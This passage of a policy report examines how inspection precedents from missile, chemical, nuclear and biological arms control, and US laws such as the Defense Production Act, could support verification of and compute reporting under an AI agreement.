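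Hughes technicians at the Votkinsk gate counted as treaty inspectors, but the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) always kept a site commander, a deputy and treaty specialists there. These officers led the team and handled communication with Soviet officials. A technician could run the sensors that measured a railway car, but an officer dealt with the Soviet side if the measurement caused a dispute. The arrangement continued under START. In 2007 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which by then was in charge of the monitoring, still had contract staff among its monitors at Votkinsk.

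This is a better precedent for company experts in an AI delegation than Magna, where company staff were on the inspected side. It shows that a government can use private employees for technical work at a sensitive site abroad and leave the talking to its officials. But Hughes employees operated equipment to examine someone else's missiles, while an AI developer's engineers might have to explain their own employer's training run.

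### What carries over to AI developers

An AI agreement could copy the escorts, the preparation teams and the division of labour at Votkinsk, but the conditions that made these arrangements work would be harder to reproduce.

Missile contractors depended on one customer, the government that had signed the treaty, and that government could make cooperation a condition of their contracts. Liang (2010) reported in Inside Defense that the Pentagon's terms for a large missile defence contract required the winner to support New START inspections at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. A company that disliked the clause could have declined to bid, but it would have had few other buyers for a missile defence system.

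AI developers sell mainly to businesses and the public. A clause in a defence contract might cover the models a developer supplies to the Pentagon, but wouldn't automatically cover a training run for its commercial products. The developer could also give up the contract if it found the inspections too burdensome.

The inspectors at Magna were also looking for a physical object. They could measure a rocket stage to see whether it was too long, and it had to leave the plant on a vehicle. An inspector at the gate would see nothing unusual if someone took a model's weights out on a drive in their pocket, or if the developer sent a copy over the internet and kept the original. At one byte per parameter, the weights of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, take up about 670 gigabytes and would fit on such a drive.

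Chips are a closer match, since inspectors can count them and could monitor a data centre's exits to help show that none had gone missing. Inspectors would not have to learn what the chips were computing. But the size limit at Magna let inspectors there pass most vehicles with little more than a look. Almost any van can carry advanced AI chips, so inspectors at a data centre would have to search far more vehicles or rely on seals and serial numbers.

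Hercules also didn't have to worry that inspections would help a commercial rival, as an AI developer might. The Soviet Union could have used American rocket secrets for its own missiles, but it would not have competed with Hercules for Pentagon contracts.

Rocket makers began to face a version of this problem in the 1990s, when Russia turned the SS-25 into a satellite launcher called Start. In 1995 the parties to START agreed to give each other technical data, development plans and photographs or drawings of launchers based on treaty missiles. They later agreed to consult before declaring a new launch site abroad, and in 2000 the American delegation stated that this would not "in any way impede legitimate activities in rendering commercial space launch services". The assurance protected launch companies' freedom to do business but did not address what competitors might learn from their development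 plans.

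## How do chemical and nuclear inspections protect company secrets?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and sends inspectors to commercial makers of ink, plastics and pesticides. Unlike Hercules and Thiokol, which built missiles for the Pentagon, these companies sell to any buyer. Many chemical weapon ingredients have peaceful uses, so a government could hide a weapons programme inside its civilian industry unless outsiders could check that industry too. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections for almost every country, including the United States and China. A company may therefore have to show its plant to an inspector from a competitor's home country, and an AI developer might have to do the same.

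### From a company's report to an inspection

Textile makers use thiodiglycol as a solvent for dyes, but it is also one chemical step from mustard gas. Suppose an American company makes 15 tonnes of it a year at a single site.

The treaty sorts the chemicals it monitors into three lists, or schedules. The UK government's guidance to British plants (2016) describes them as a rough ranking by commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no commercial use. Thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in very large quantities, such as phosgene, an ingredient of many plastics.

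A company reports first to its own government. Every party must have a national authority, an office that collects data from domestic companies and deals with the OPCW. An Indian bill on Indian Kanoon, a legal database, lists typical duties of this office, including checking declarations for accuracy, coordinating inspections and protecting confidential information. In the United States the State Department is the national authority, though companies send most of their reports to the Commerce Department.

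The government then declares the site to the OPCW. It must declare any site that handles more than 1 tonne of thiodiglycol a year, and sites above 10 tonnes are open to routine inspection. The UK government (2025) notes that Schedule 2 declaration thresholds are one-tenth of the inspection thresholds. The company with 15 tonnes is over both, while a rival that made 5 tonnes would be declared but not normally inspected.

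The Schedule 2 rules in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* require the OPCW to give the government at least 48 hours' notice before a team reaches the plant. The inspectors can stay for up to 96 hours. They check that the declared quantities are right, that nobody has diverted the thiodiglycol to a forbidden use, and that the site is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. During the first visit they also draft a facility agreement, which sets out what later teams may see, which records they may read and how they may take samples. No site has to accept more than two of these routine inspections a year.

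Schedule 3 plants face lighter inspection rules. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives them 120 hours' notice and limits a visit to 24 hours. It also limits a country's annual visits to 20 or to three plus 5% of its sites, whichever is lower, counting both Schedule 3 sites and some plants that make unscheduled chemicals. A country with 100 such sites would receive at most eight visits a year. The limit of 20 applies from 340 sites, so a very large chemical industry faces proportionately fewer inspections than a medium-sized one.

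### Managed access

The inspectors at the thiodiglycol site concentrate on the plant that makes the chemical. They may also ask to see the building next door, where the company makes something unrelated by a secret process. If the facility agreement does not cover that building, the rules of *managed access* apply, which let a site protect its secrets while still answering the inspectors' question.

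Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex lists some ways to protect secrets during an inspection. Staff can remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. They can also limit chemical analysis to whether a listed chemical is present, and let the inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of touring them all. A government that refuses full access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

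Suppose inspectors want to know whether a reaction vessel has ever held mustard gas. The company covers the gauges, because the temperature and pressure would reveal its process, then lets the inspectors wipe a valve and test the sample. The OPCW's analytical software can run in a mode that compares the sample with a library of relevant chemicals and hides everything else. The inspectors learn that the sample contains no trace of mustard gas, without learning how the company makes its product.

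The method depends on asking a narrow question that a physical trace can answer, such as whether a vessel has held mustard gas. It is harder to establish whether a computing cluster trained one model or five, because the evidence is in the same records that contain the developer's secrets.

Managed access has also been tested less severely than its designers expected. They wrote the Part X rules mainly for *challenge inspections*, in which one state accuses another of cheating and demands access to a particular site at short notice. No state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. Thousands of routine visits show that companies can tolerate inspectors who are checking paperwork, but they don't show how well the rules would work between two hostile governments.

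### What companies declare, and who sees it

The treaty uses national totals and plant-by-plant declarations side by side, and it asks for less detail about Schedule 3 chemicals.

| Fact | Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol | Schedule 3, such as phosgene |
|---|---|---|
| Output, imports and exports of the whole country | National total, with trade broken down by partner country | The same |
| Owner, address and main activities | Plant by plant | Plant by plant |
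| Amount made at the site | Exact figure | One of five ranges, from 30–200 tonnes to above 100,000 tonnes |
| Production capacity | Plant by plant | Not required |
| Purpose of production | Site by site | Site by site |

The OPCW receives all of this, but other governments do not automatically get all of it. Any party may ask for a list of declared sites with their owners, addresses, main activities and chemicals. Under the Verification Annex, this list does not include a site's output, its capacity or the purpose of its production. A Chinese official could thus learn from the list that the American company makes thiodiglycol, but not that it makes 15 tonnes.

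The ranges for Schedule 3 are a precedent for declaring a training run as between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. They are wide enough that a plant could increase its output ninefold, from 11,000 to 99,000 tonnes, without leaving its range. This hardly matters when the danger is that a plant will make a different chemical, but it would matter a great deal if the treaty limited the quantity itself.

When a country has only one producer of a chemical, the national total reveals that company's figure. Governments also need each company's figures to calculate the total. According to UK government guidance, the British form for national totals has sections on suppliers and customers, so British officials may learn more about a company's trade than they pass on to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

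### The OPCW's rules on secrets

OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is as binding on the treaty's parties as the main articles, limits the organisation to the minimum data it needs for its work. Staff may see confidential information only if their job requires it, and they must store it, as far as possible, in a form that doesn't identify the plant. Inspectors may not record information they happen to see that is unrelated to compliance. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the duty not to disclose continues after that.

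Information counts as confidential if the state that provided it says so. In its confidentiality policy, the OPCW (2017) divides such information into three levels by the harm that a leak could do:

- *Restricted* information could harm a state, a company or the treaty. Examples are general reports on inspections and routine confidential letters.
- *Protected* information could do substantial damage. This covers unpublished facts about production processes, and most inspection reports.
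- *Highly Protected* information could do serious damage. It includes samples, process diagrams, site plans and lists of customers with the quantities they bought.

A government can classify its declarations at any of the three levels. Other governments may still see company data classified at the highest level, because the policy states that a high classification does not block distribution that the treaty requires. The classification only determines how people must handle a document that the treaty entitles them to receive.

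In most inspections, the policy allows the most sensitive papers, such as process diagrams, to stay at the plant, where inspectors read them and hand them back, so the papers never enter the system. An AI agreement could treat training logs the same way. The developer would still have to trust inspectors not to disclose what they remember, but would not have to rely on the security of a building in another country.

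If a government complains of a leak, the OPCW's Director-General must investigate. He can interview staff, demand to know how other governments have handled the information, and consult company representatives nominated by a state. He can discipline employees and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them.

A government that disagrees with the Director-General's findings can take the case to the Confidentiality Commission, which handles disputes about leaks and is not a compliance commission in the sense used elsewhere in this report. It has 20 members, four from each of five regions, who serve in a personal capacity for two years at a time. The policy lists the chemical industry as a suitable background for members, along with law and data security. The commission tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report, which is not binding unless two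 governments have agreed beforehand to accept a binding decision.

Companies have no right to bring a case before the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission. It hears disputes between a state and the OPCW, disputes between two states, and others referred to it by the parties' annual conference. A company that suspected a leak would first have to persuade its own government to act, which might prefer to avoid a quarrel. Even if the leak were proven, the OPCW would not owe the company compensation, because the Confidentiality Annex frees the organization from liability for breaches by its staff.

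### The American law of 1998

Congress made the US government liable for those losses in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, which requires companies to cooperate with the treaty and gives them unusually extensive protection in return. The Act is the closest model for a US law on AI declarations.

Section 401 requires companies to keep records and send reports to the government, which may ask only for the minimum that the OPCW needs. Section 405 makes refusal unlawful. As originally written, section 501 set civil fines of up to $5,000 for a reporting violation and up to $25,000 for obstructing an inspection, and up to a year in prison for anyone who knowingly broke either rule. These fines are small for a big company, so the threat of prison probably matters more.

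Inspectors need the owner's consent or a warrant. Under section 305 the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason", a rule that reflects the Constitution's limits on searches. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. The judge must grant it promptly if the government shows, among other things, that the site has to report under the Act and that inspectors have not already visited too often that year. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law, and a foreign government's suspicion might not be enough.

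Congress also limited what inspectors may see and who may accompany them. Section 304 excludes research data, prices, sales and personnel records from inspection unless the treaty requires them. For an AI developer, research data would be most of what an inspector wanted. Section 303 requires an FBI agent to accompany every team. It also bars staff of the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety agency, so that companies need not fear that a weapons inspection will lead to an environmental or safety fine. AI developers might want competition and copyright investigators barred for the same reason.

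Section 302 lets the company help prepare for the negotiation of its own facility agreement. The company may also observe the talks between its government and the OPCW, as far as the treaty allows, but the law gives it no right to take part in them.

Section 304 also bars sending samples to laboratories outside the United States. This prevents foreign laboratories from studying a company's product, but it means that the other parties have to trust an analysis done on American soil. Section 307 lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, a right that the treaty does not give. Any other government could pass the same clause, and the United States would then have trouble objecting when that government kept inspectors out of a suspicious plant.

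Once the government has the data, section 404 exempts confidential business information from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public ask for federal records. An official who deliberately leaks it can go to prison for five years. Exceptions allow disclosure to the OPCW and other treaty parties, committees of Congress and law enforcement. The government can also publish the information if it decides that doing so is in the national interest, but it must usually give the company 30 days' notice, and a hearing if the company objects.

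If a foreign rival starts using a plant's secret process after an inspection, section 103 lets the company sue the United States for the loss, even though the inspector was not an American official. The company must first give a year's notice, during which the State Department tries to get redress abroad. In court, it must present a plausible case that the inspectors or their organisation took or revealed the secret, which the government must then disprove. The judge should consider how valuable the secret was, whether others already had it, and whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

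That shift in the burden of proof helps the company considerably, since it can rarely trace a secret's route from a plant in Ohio to a factory overseas. It also makes taxpayers insure the company against the loss of its secrets. Claims over chemical processes might be affordable, but a developer that lost the methods behind a leading AI model could claim many billions of dollars.

The Act tries to shift the cost of a leak to those responsible. If a court holds the United States liable for what an inspector did, section 103 imposes at least ten years of sanctions on the inspector and on any foreign company that knowingly helped him reveal the secret. These sanctions include freezing their assets and barring loans from American banks and exports of controlled technology. A government that knowingly encouraged the leak faces at least five years of sanctions, which the president can waive on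 national security grounds. American companies can also sue foreign firms that used what the inspectors revealed. Much of this would add little against China, because the United States has refused to sell it weapons since 1989 and already restricts its access to advanced chips.

Sections 102 and 308 of the 1998 Act forbid the government to make anyone waive constitutional rights for purposes of the chemical treaty in order to win a federal contract. If Congress copied the Act for AI, officials could not use a Pentagon contract to obtain a developer's advance consent to searches, a method that worked with missile contractors.

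### Nuclear plants and the secrets of the centrifuge

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors discovered they had missed a large secret programme in Iraq, and in 1997 the agency adopted a model Additional Protocol. States that accept it report on more of their nuclear industry, including companies that make centrifuge parts but handle no uranium, and give inspectors access to more places.

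Under Article 7 of the protocol, a state can use managed access to protect commercial secrets, keep people safe, or stop bomb-related knowledge from spreading. It must still let the agency do whatever is necessary to give credible assurance that the place has no undeclared nuclear activities. The agency usually gives 24 hours' notice, but only two hours or less for a building on a site where inspectors are already at work.

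The United States, which has nuclear weapons, accepted the protocol voluntarily and brought it into force in 2009. It kept a national security exclusion, which lets it withhold any activity of direct national security significance and any place or information connected with that activity. China's version is even narrower and mainly covers its nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

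Other countries can accept the American exclusion because they already know the United States has nuclear weapons. Under an AI agreement, the work a government would most want to exclude, such as training models for its armed forces, would be the work the other side wanted to check. If both parties had exclusions this broad, they could verify only civilian systems such as chatbots.

The problem was more acute in uranium enrichment. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Plants link thousands of centrifuges into groups called cascades. Most power stations need uranium enriched to no more than about 5%, while bombs use roughly 90%. An operator could switch from making fuel to making bomb material by changing how the centrifuges connect or by running the gas through them again.

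Inspectors can weigh and test the uranium gas that enters and leaves an enrichment plant without going near a centrifuge. This would reveal missing uranium, but it might not reveal that an operator had brought in undeclared uranium and enriched it to bomb grade between visits. To rule that out, somebody had to look inside the cascade hall, where the centrifuges run. But doing so could expose the design of the machines, which was valuable to competitors and even more valuable to governments that wanted a bomb.

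Between 1980 and 1983 the countries with centrifuge technology worked on a solution in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia took part, with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. They agreed that inspectors could demand entry to the cascade hall without warning a limited number of times a year, typically four to 12. The operator had to let them in within two hours. Inside, they followed an agreed route, looked at the pipework and took radiation readings from it. The centrifuges kept spinning in their casings, and staff could cover other sensitive parts.

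The compromise worked because the two hours gave the operator enough time to cover a secret component but far too little to rebuild the pipes of a cascade that had been making bomb-grade uranium.

A data centre would pass only part of this test. Staff couldn't recable 100,000 chips in two hours, so an unannounced inspector could see how the chips were connected and estimate how large a training run they could support. But an operator can stop a program and delete its files in minutes, so checking what the chips had been computing would require records that were made before the inspector arrived and that the operator could not alter.

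The inspection arrangement protected a centrifuge design that had already leaked without any inspector's involvement. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge plans and took them home to Pakistan, where he used them to build the country's enrichment programme.

### Why the United States rejected inspections for biology

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began to negotiate a protocol to add them. By 2001, the draft required governments to declare certain laboratories and production plants, some of which would then receive visits. It also allowed investigations when one government accused another. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations in Geneva that the United States could not support the draft and that no redrafting would fix it. He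 argued that it would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

The American drug industry had been making the second argument for years through its trade association, PhRMA. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a living strain of bacteria or yeast that it has spent years improving. An inspector who swabbed a fermenter could take the strain away and grow it in any competent laboratory. Companies also worried about what visitors could learn from the equipment and growing conditions, and about the harm to their reputations if newspapers reported that inspectors were looking for germ weapons at a vaccine plant. PhRMA could accept investigations of serious accusations, with safeguards against frivolous ones, but it opposed routine visits to plants that were not under suspicion.

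Several governments had tried out such visits. Canada and the Netherlands inspected a large vaccine plant together in the early 1990s, and Britain and Brazil later held their own practice visit. The organisers generally reported that visitors could get a good idea of what a plant did without learning its commercial secrets, provided that the staff had prepared. This evidence is encouraging but not very strong, because the visitors came from friendly governments that mostly wanted the protocol to succeed, and organisers reporting soon afterwards could hardly have known whether anyone had remembered something useful.

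Defenders of the protocol replied that the draft already met most of the industry's objections. It included the chemical treaty's promises to work in the least intrusive way and ask only for necessary data. At one stage of the negotiations, only four disputed passages remained in the article on confidentiality and six in its annex. During routine visits, the host government would control access and could refuse sampling. Defenders also pointed out that drug companies regularly admitted government inspectors to check the safety of their medicines. The companies answered that those inspectors worked for regulators with a legal duty to protect what they saw, not for a body with staff from dozens of countries.

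The American government based its other argument on the concessions on access. If a country could decide what visitors saw, a cheat could steer them away from the evidence. Washington could therefore describe the same visit as too weak to find a weapon and still strong enough to expose a secret. Both complaints can be true, because an honest company may accidentally reveal something in a plant where a dishonest one would have hidden everything. It is hard for a negotiator to satisfy both, because each protection for companies makes the inspection less useful to the other side.

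The rejection was meant to protect the administration's research on defences against germ weapons as well as commercial secrets. In September 2001, press reports revealed that some of that research was secret and close to the limits of the treaty. The chemical industry had behaved differently from the drug industry. Its American trade association helped to shape the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and then lobbied the Senate to approve it. Governments had also held trial inspections at chemical plants while they were still writing that treaty, so its confidentiality rules could draw on what went wrong.

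Model weights are more like a bacterial strain than 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol, because a thief needs only one copy. AI developers would therefore have good reason to repeat the drug companies' arguments, and a government that already disliked an agreement could use those arguments as an excuse.

### Has the OPCW kept companies' secrets?

No OPCW inspectors are publicly known to have passed a company's secrets to a competitor. No dispute over a company's secrets is publicly known to have come before the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission, which held its 27th annual meeting in October 2025 (*Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, 2025).

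The organisation has had leaks of another kind. In 2019 an internal engineering assessment of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, appeared on the internet. The Director-General ordered an investigation, which concluded in February 2020 that two former officials had broken their confidentiality obligations. The case shows that secrecy agreements do not stop a person who is determined to speak. It also shows that the OPCW can detect a breach and report on it when the document turns up in public. (Russian military intelligence officers tried to hack the organisation from outside in 2018, and Dutch authorities caught them.)

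A leaked company secret would probably not become public. A rival that received it would use it quietly, and the victim might blame a former employee or a hacker, or assume the rival had done its own research. A company that suspected an inspector might keep quiet to avoid alarming its investors. Even if it complained, the full report would be confidential, and other governments could ask only for a version without the sensitive details.

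If each leak had a one in ten chance of ever becoming publicly known, ten separate leaks would all stay hidden about 35% of the time (0.9^10), so a clean public record would not be surprising even after ten leaks. It would be strong evidence against a much larger number, because 50 leaks would all stay hidden only about 0.5% of the time. The one in ten figure is a guess, and if the real chance is lower, a clean record is even weaker evidence that few leaks occurred.

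The record is still some evidence that inspectors don't regularly steal secrets. The OPCW has inspected industrial sites several thousand times, and regular theft would probably have led companies to complain and governments to restrict access. But many of the processes inspectors saw were decades old and of little value to a rival. An inspector with access to a leading AI developer's training records would be a much more attractive target for bribery or recruitment.

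Congress provided for better evidence in Section 309 of the 1998 Act, which requires the president to report every year on possible industrial espionage by inspectors and to identify anyone who claims to have lost trade secrets. Each report must have classified and unclassified versions. A similar report under an AI agreement would include complaints that companies did not want to make in public, but not thefts that the victims never noticed.

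## Which US laws could make AI developers disclose data for a treaty?

The 1998 Act applies only to chemicals, and the United States has no equivalent for AI. If it signed an agreement with China tomorrow, officials would have to collect the data under laws that Congress passed for other purposes. Suppose the agreement required a modest quarterly report listing the chips, dates and total compute of every training run above 10^26 FLOP. Four federal laws might let officials demand parts of that report. The Defense Production Act (DPA) comes closest to covering all of it, but in early December 2026 it was days from expiring.

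### What section 705 can demand

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry towards military needs. To collect the information needed for this, Section 705 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) lets the president require reports from any person or company, order them to keep records, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The Commerce Department does much of this work through compulsory surveys of manufacturers.

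Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal or "other responsible agency" already has adequate data. A developer that had reported to a state government might try to cite the second condition to refuse a request, but that argument would fail if the state had never asked about chips.

If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order compliance and punish further refusal as contempt. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would hardly matter to a developer that spends billions of dollars on chips, but its executives would take the prison term seriously, and a judge in a contempt case can impose daily fines until the company complies.

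The section also gives a company some control over its most sensitive files. Officials can't make it bring records to Washington if it supplies a certified copy or signs a stipulation, which is a formal agreement about what the records contain. A developer could stipulate that a run took 69 million chip-hours and keep the logs on its own premises. Officials would still have the right to inspect the logs there, so giving a false figure would be risky.

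### The different power that Hegseth threatened to use

Title I of the DPA contains a better-known power, to make companies accept government orders. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the DPA against Anthropic, the developer of Claude, unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) concluded that Hegseth probably had Title I in mind.

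Title I lets the president put a government order ahead of a company's other customers, which happens regularly in defence procurement. He can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he sets. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so nobody knows how far the courts would let it go. Rozenshtein thought the government had a better argument than Anthropic if it only wanted Claude on different contract terms, but that its case would be weaker if it wanted the company to retrain the model.

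Title I of the DPA is meant for obtaining goods and services, so it would be awkward to use for obtaining facts. The government might try to order a verification service, in which a developer's engineers repeat part of a training run while an inspector watches. The developer would answer that it doesn't sell that service. A Commerce Department regulation, which Rozenshtein cites, normally lets companies reject orders for items they don't supply or services they don't perform. The department can override that rule, but a court would then have to decide whether the DPA lets the government demand something a company has never sold.

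The threat of a Title I order may get a developer to cooperate even if the order itself would not. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who observed that having a power in reserve can be enough to get cooperation. A developer facing such an order might prefer to file a quarterly form under section 705.

### The reporting rule of 2023

The government has used section 705 for AI once. In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require two kinds of report.

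Developers had to report on any model they trained, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The reports covered training plans, who held the model weights, how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. A cluster counted if it was in one data centre, had very fast connections between its machines, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

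The two main thresholds fit together quite well. A cluster exactly at the limit, working at 40% utilisation, performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

So a company with a reportable cluster could complete a reportable training run in about a month. The cluster rule was imprecise because the order did not specify a number format for measuring speed. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example have a combined peak speed of 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second in the 16-bit format, 1% under the limit, but are well over it in the faster 8-bit format.

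Commerce sent developers a first survey in early 2024, and in September it proposed making the reports quarterly. Each quarter, a company would have had to declare any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. Without the requirement to declare planned runs, a company could have started and finished a 29-day run between two reports. The department would then have sent the company detailed questions, with 30 days to answer. Commerce expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

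This report was nearly what a compliance commission would want, but it would have gone only to the US government. The reporting never became routine, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before Commerce had issued a final rule. A treaty partner would certainly remember how easily that happened. If American declarations depended on an executive order, a new president could end them in a day without formally leaving the treaty.

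### Can section 705 support routine reports?

No court has answered this, because the 2024 proposal never took effect and no developer is publicly known to have challenged the survey.

The wording of section 705 suggests that the government can require information repeatedly. The section lets the president act "by regulation" and order companies to keep records as well as send reports, which would make little sense if he could ask only once. The government has also used it for routine collection before. The amendment history in the U.S. Code refers to information that the Office of Price Stabilization, which controlled prices during the Korean War, had obtained under the section.

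The purpose of the disclosure is a bigger problem, because section 705 covers information that is necessary or appropriate for enforcing or administering the DPA itself. The price office could meet that test because the DPA then contained the price controls it enforced. The DPA now contains no limits on AI that a quarterly report could help to enforce. The government would have to rely on a sentence that Congress added in 2003, which allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

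The Biden administration argued that the armed forces would depend on advanced models, so the government had to know who was building them and whether they were secure and reliable. The Defense Production Act (DPA) supports this argument by defining national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. According to Rozenshtein, the 2023 executive order also makes it harder for a developer to claim that the DPA doesn't apply to AI. That is a fair point about politics, but the order offers little support in court because no judge ever reviewed it.

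Ball and Frazier (2026) argue against this use of the DPA in *Kicking the Tires*, a response to reports that the Trump administration might require developers to submit new models for government review. In their view, the information power has a minor, supporting role, which is to let officials inspect books and properties and find weak points in supply chains. They conclude that forcing a company to disclose a model "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities". The major questions doctrine could also support their argument, because it makes judges reluctant to read a power of great economic or political importance into vague wording. The Supreme Court had used the doctrine earlier that year against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

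Ball and Frazier's argument is strong against compulsory access to models but weaker against a short report on compute. A count of chips and a set of dates look a lot like the books and records they accept the government can inspect, and a form for 15 companies hardly seems a question of vast economic importance. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported that Trump claimed the DPA and existing security laws already let the government rein in threats from AI, but that experts warned nobody had tested such tools on the most advanced models.

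A treaty would make the question of purpose harder, because the report would exist to assure China that the United States was keeping a promise rather than to study American industry. Officials could run a real industry study and use the same figures in the declaration. But if every question on the form matched an article of the treaty, a developer could fairly call the study a pretext.

The government would probably win a case about a brief compute report that it also used for defence planning, but it would probably lose if it used section 705 to demand model weights or to watch every job in a data centre. Both predictions are uncertain.

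### A law with an expiry date

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), but the law still lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025.

Congress has recently begun renewing the Defense Production Act for very short periods. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records that the annual defence bill moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026. Congress then extended it again in a stopgap funding law, which Trump signed in early September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) gives the new date as 11 December, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*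 (2026) confirms that the signed law extended the Act's powers.

That date is also the deadline for funding the government. Funding talks were deadlocked on 20 November, according to the law firm newsletter Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), which described a shutdown as increasingly possible. On 24 November, Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reported that some leading Democrats, whose party had just won control of the next Congress, wanted another short extension into January. That extension would be an obvious place to renew the DPA again, although Congress would not have to include it. The annual defence bill, which carried the renewal a year earlier, was also stuck and had not reached the Senate floor by the end of October, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

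If the DPA did lapse, the president's power to obtain information might last another two years, because section 705 grants it while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the U.S. Code section titled *Termination of chapter* lists the few sections that outlast the expiry date, and 705 is not one of them. The government would argue that the two-year clause would have no effect if section 705 expired with the rest of the Act. A developer would reply that Congress could have listed section 705 with the other exceptions and didn't. The developer would still be liable for any violation before the lapse, because another section of the Act preserves those cases.

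The House Financial Services Committee has approved a longer renewal, H.R. 7688, by 41 votes to none. It would extend the Act to September 2031 and raise the maximum fine under section 705 to $100,000. The president could no longer use section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, a category that might include some records of users' chatbot conversations. The bill would also set up a subcommittee on emerging technology that would cover AI, among other subjects. But the bill doesn't mention treaties, and it had no Senate companion in August.

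H.R. 7688 would restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The bill was introduced on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's threat to Anthropic (U.S. Congress, *To modernize and reauthorize the Defense Production Act of 1950*, 2026). The restriction may be weaker than it looks, because dozens of national emergencies are usually in force at once and the president can declare another.

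### Emergency powers, export controls and the FTC

Three other federal laws let officials demand information from companies. Their penalties can be severe, but each law's purpose limits its use for a treaty.

| Law | What officials can demand | Purpose | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Records and sworn reports about transactions that involve a foreign interest | Dealing with a declared emergency whose source is largely abroad | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for wilful violations |
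| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Books, records and other information from exporters and others subject to the law | Controlling exports for national security and foreign policy | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for wilful violations |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 6(b) | Annual or special reports from most companies | Studying business conduct, mainly for competition and consumer protection | Daily fines for missing reports; up to three years in prison for false ones |

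The emergency law applies only when there is a foreign connection. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed using it to require American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The government would then have had information a commission might want, such as a Chinese firm's use of chips in Virginia. The rule would not have covered an American developer training its own model on its own chips in the United States.

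Ball and Frazier dismiss the emergency law in one sentence as a basis for reviewing American models, which seems right for domestic training runs. It would also be odd to use the law to carry out an agreement with China, because the president would have to declare, or keep in force, an emergency caused from abroad, quite possibly by China.

Export controls give a company that needs a licence a reason to cooperate. Commerce can grant the licence on condition that the company reports who uses its chips and where. This could give the commission good data on American chips in other countries. But most chips in American data centres never need an export licence, so this method would miss the biggest clusters.

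Export controls can cover models as well as chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued a rule covering the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. Under such a rule, a developer would need a licence to send the weights abroad or, in some cases, to show the underlying technology to a foreign employee, but not to train the model in the United States.

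Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act looks like the best legal basis for routine reports, because it expressly lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) require annual ones. The FTC does not need to suspect a company of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to answer questions about their AI investments and partnerships, and its staff published a report on the answers a year later.

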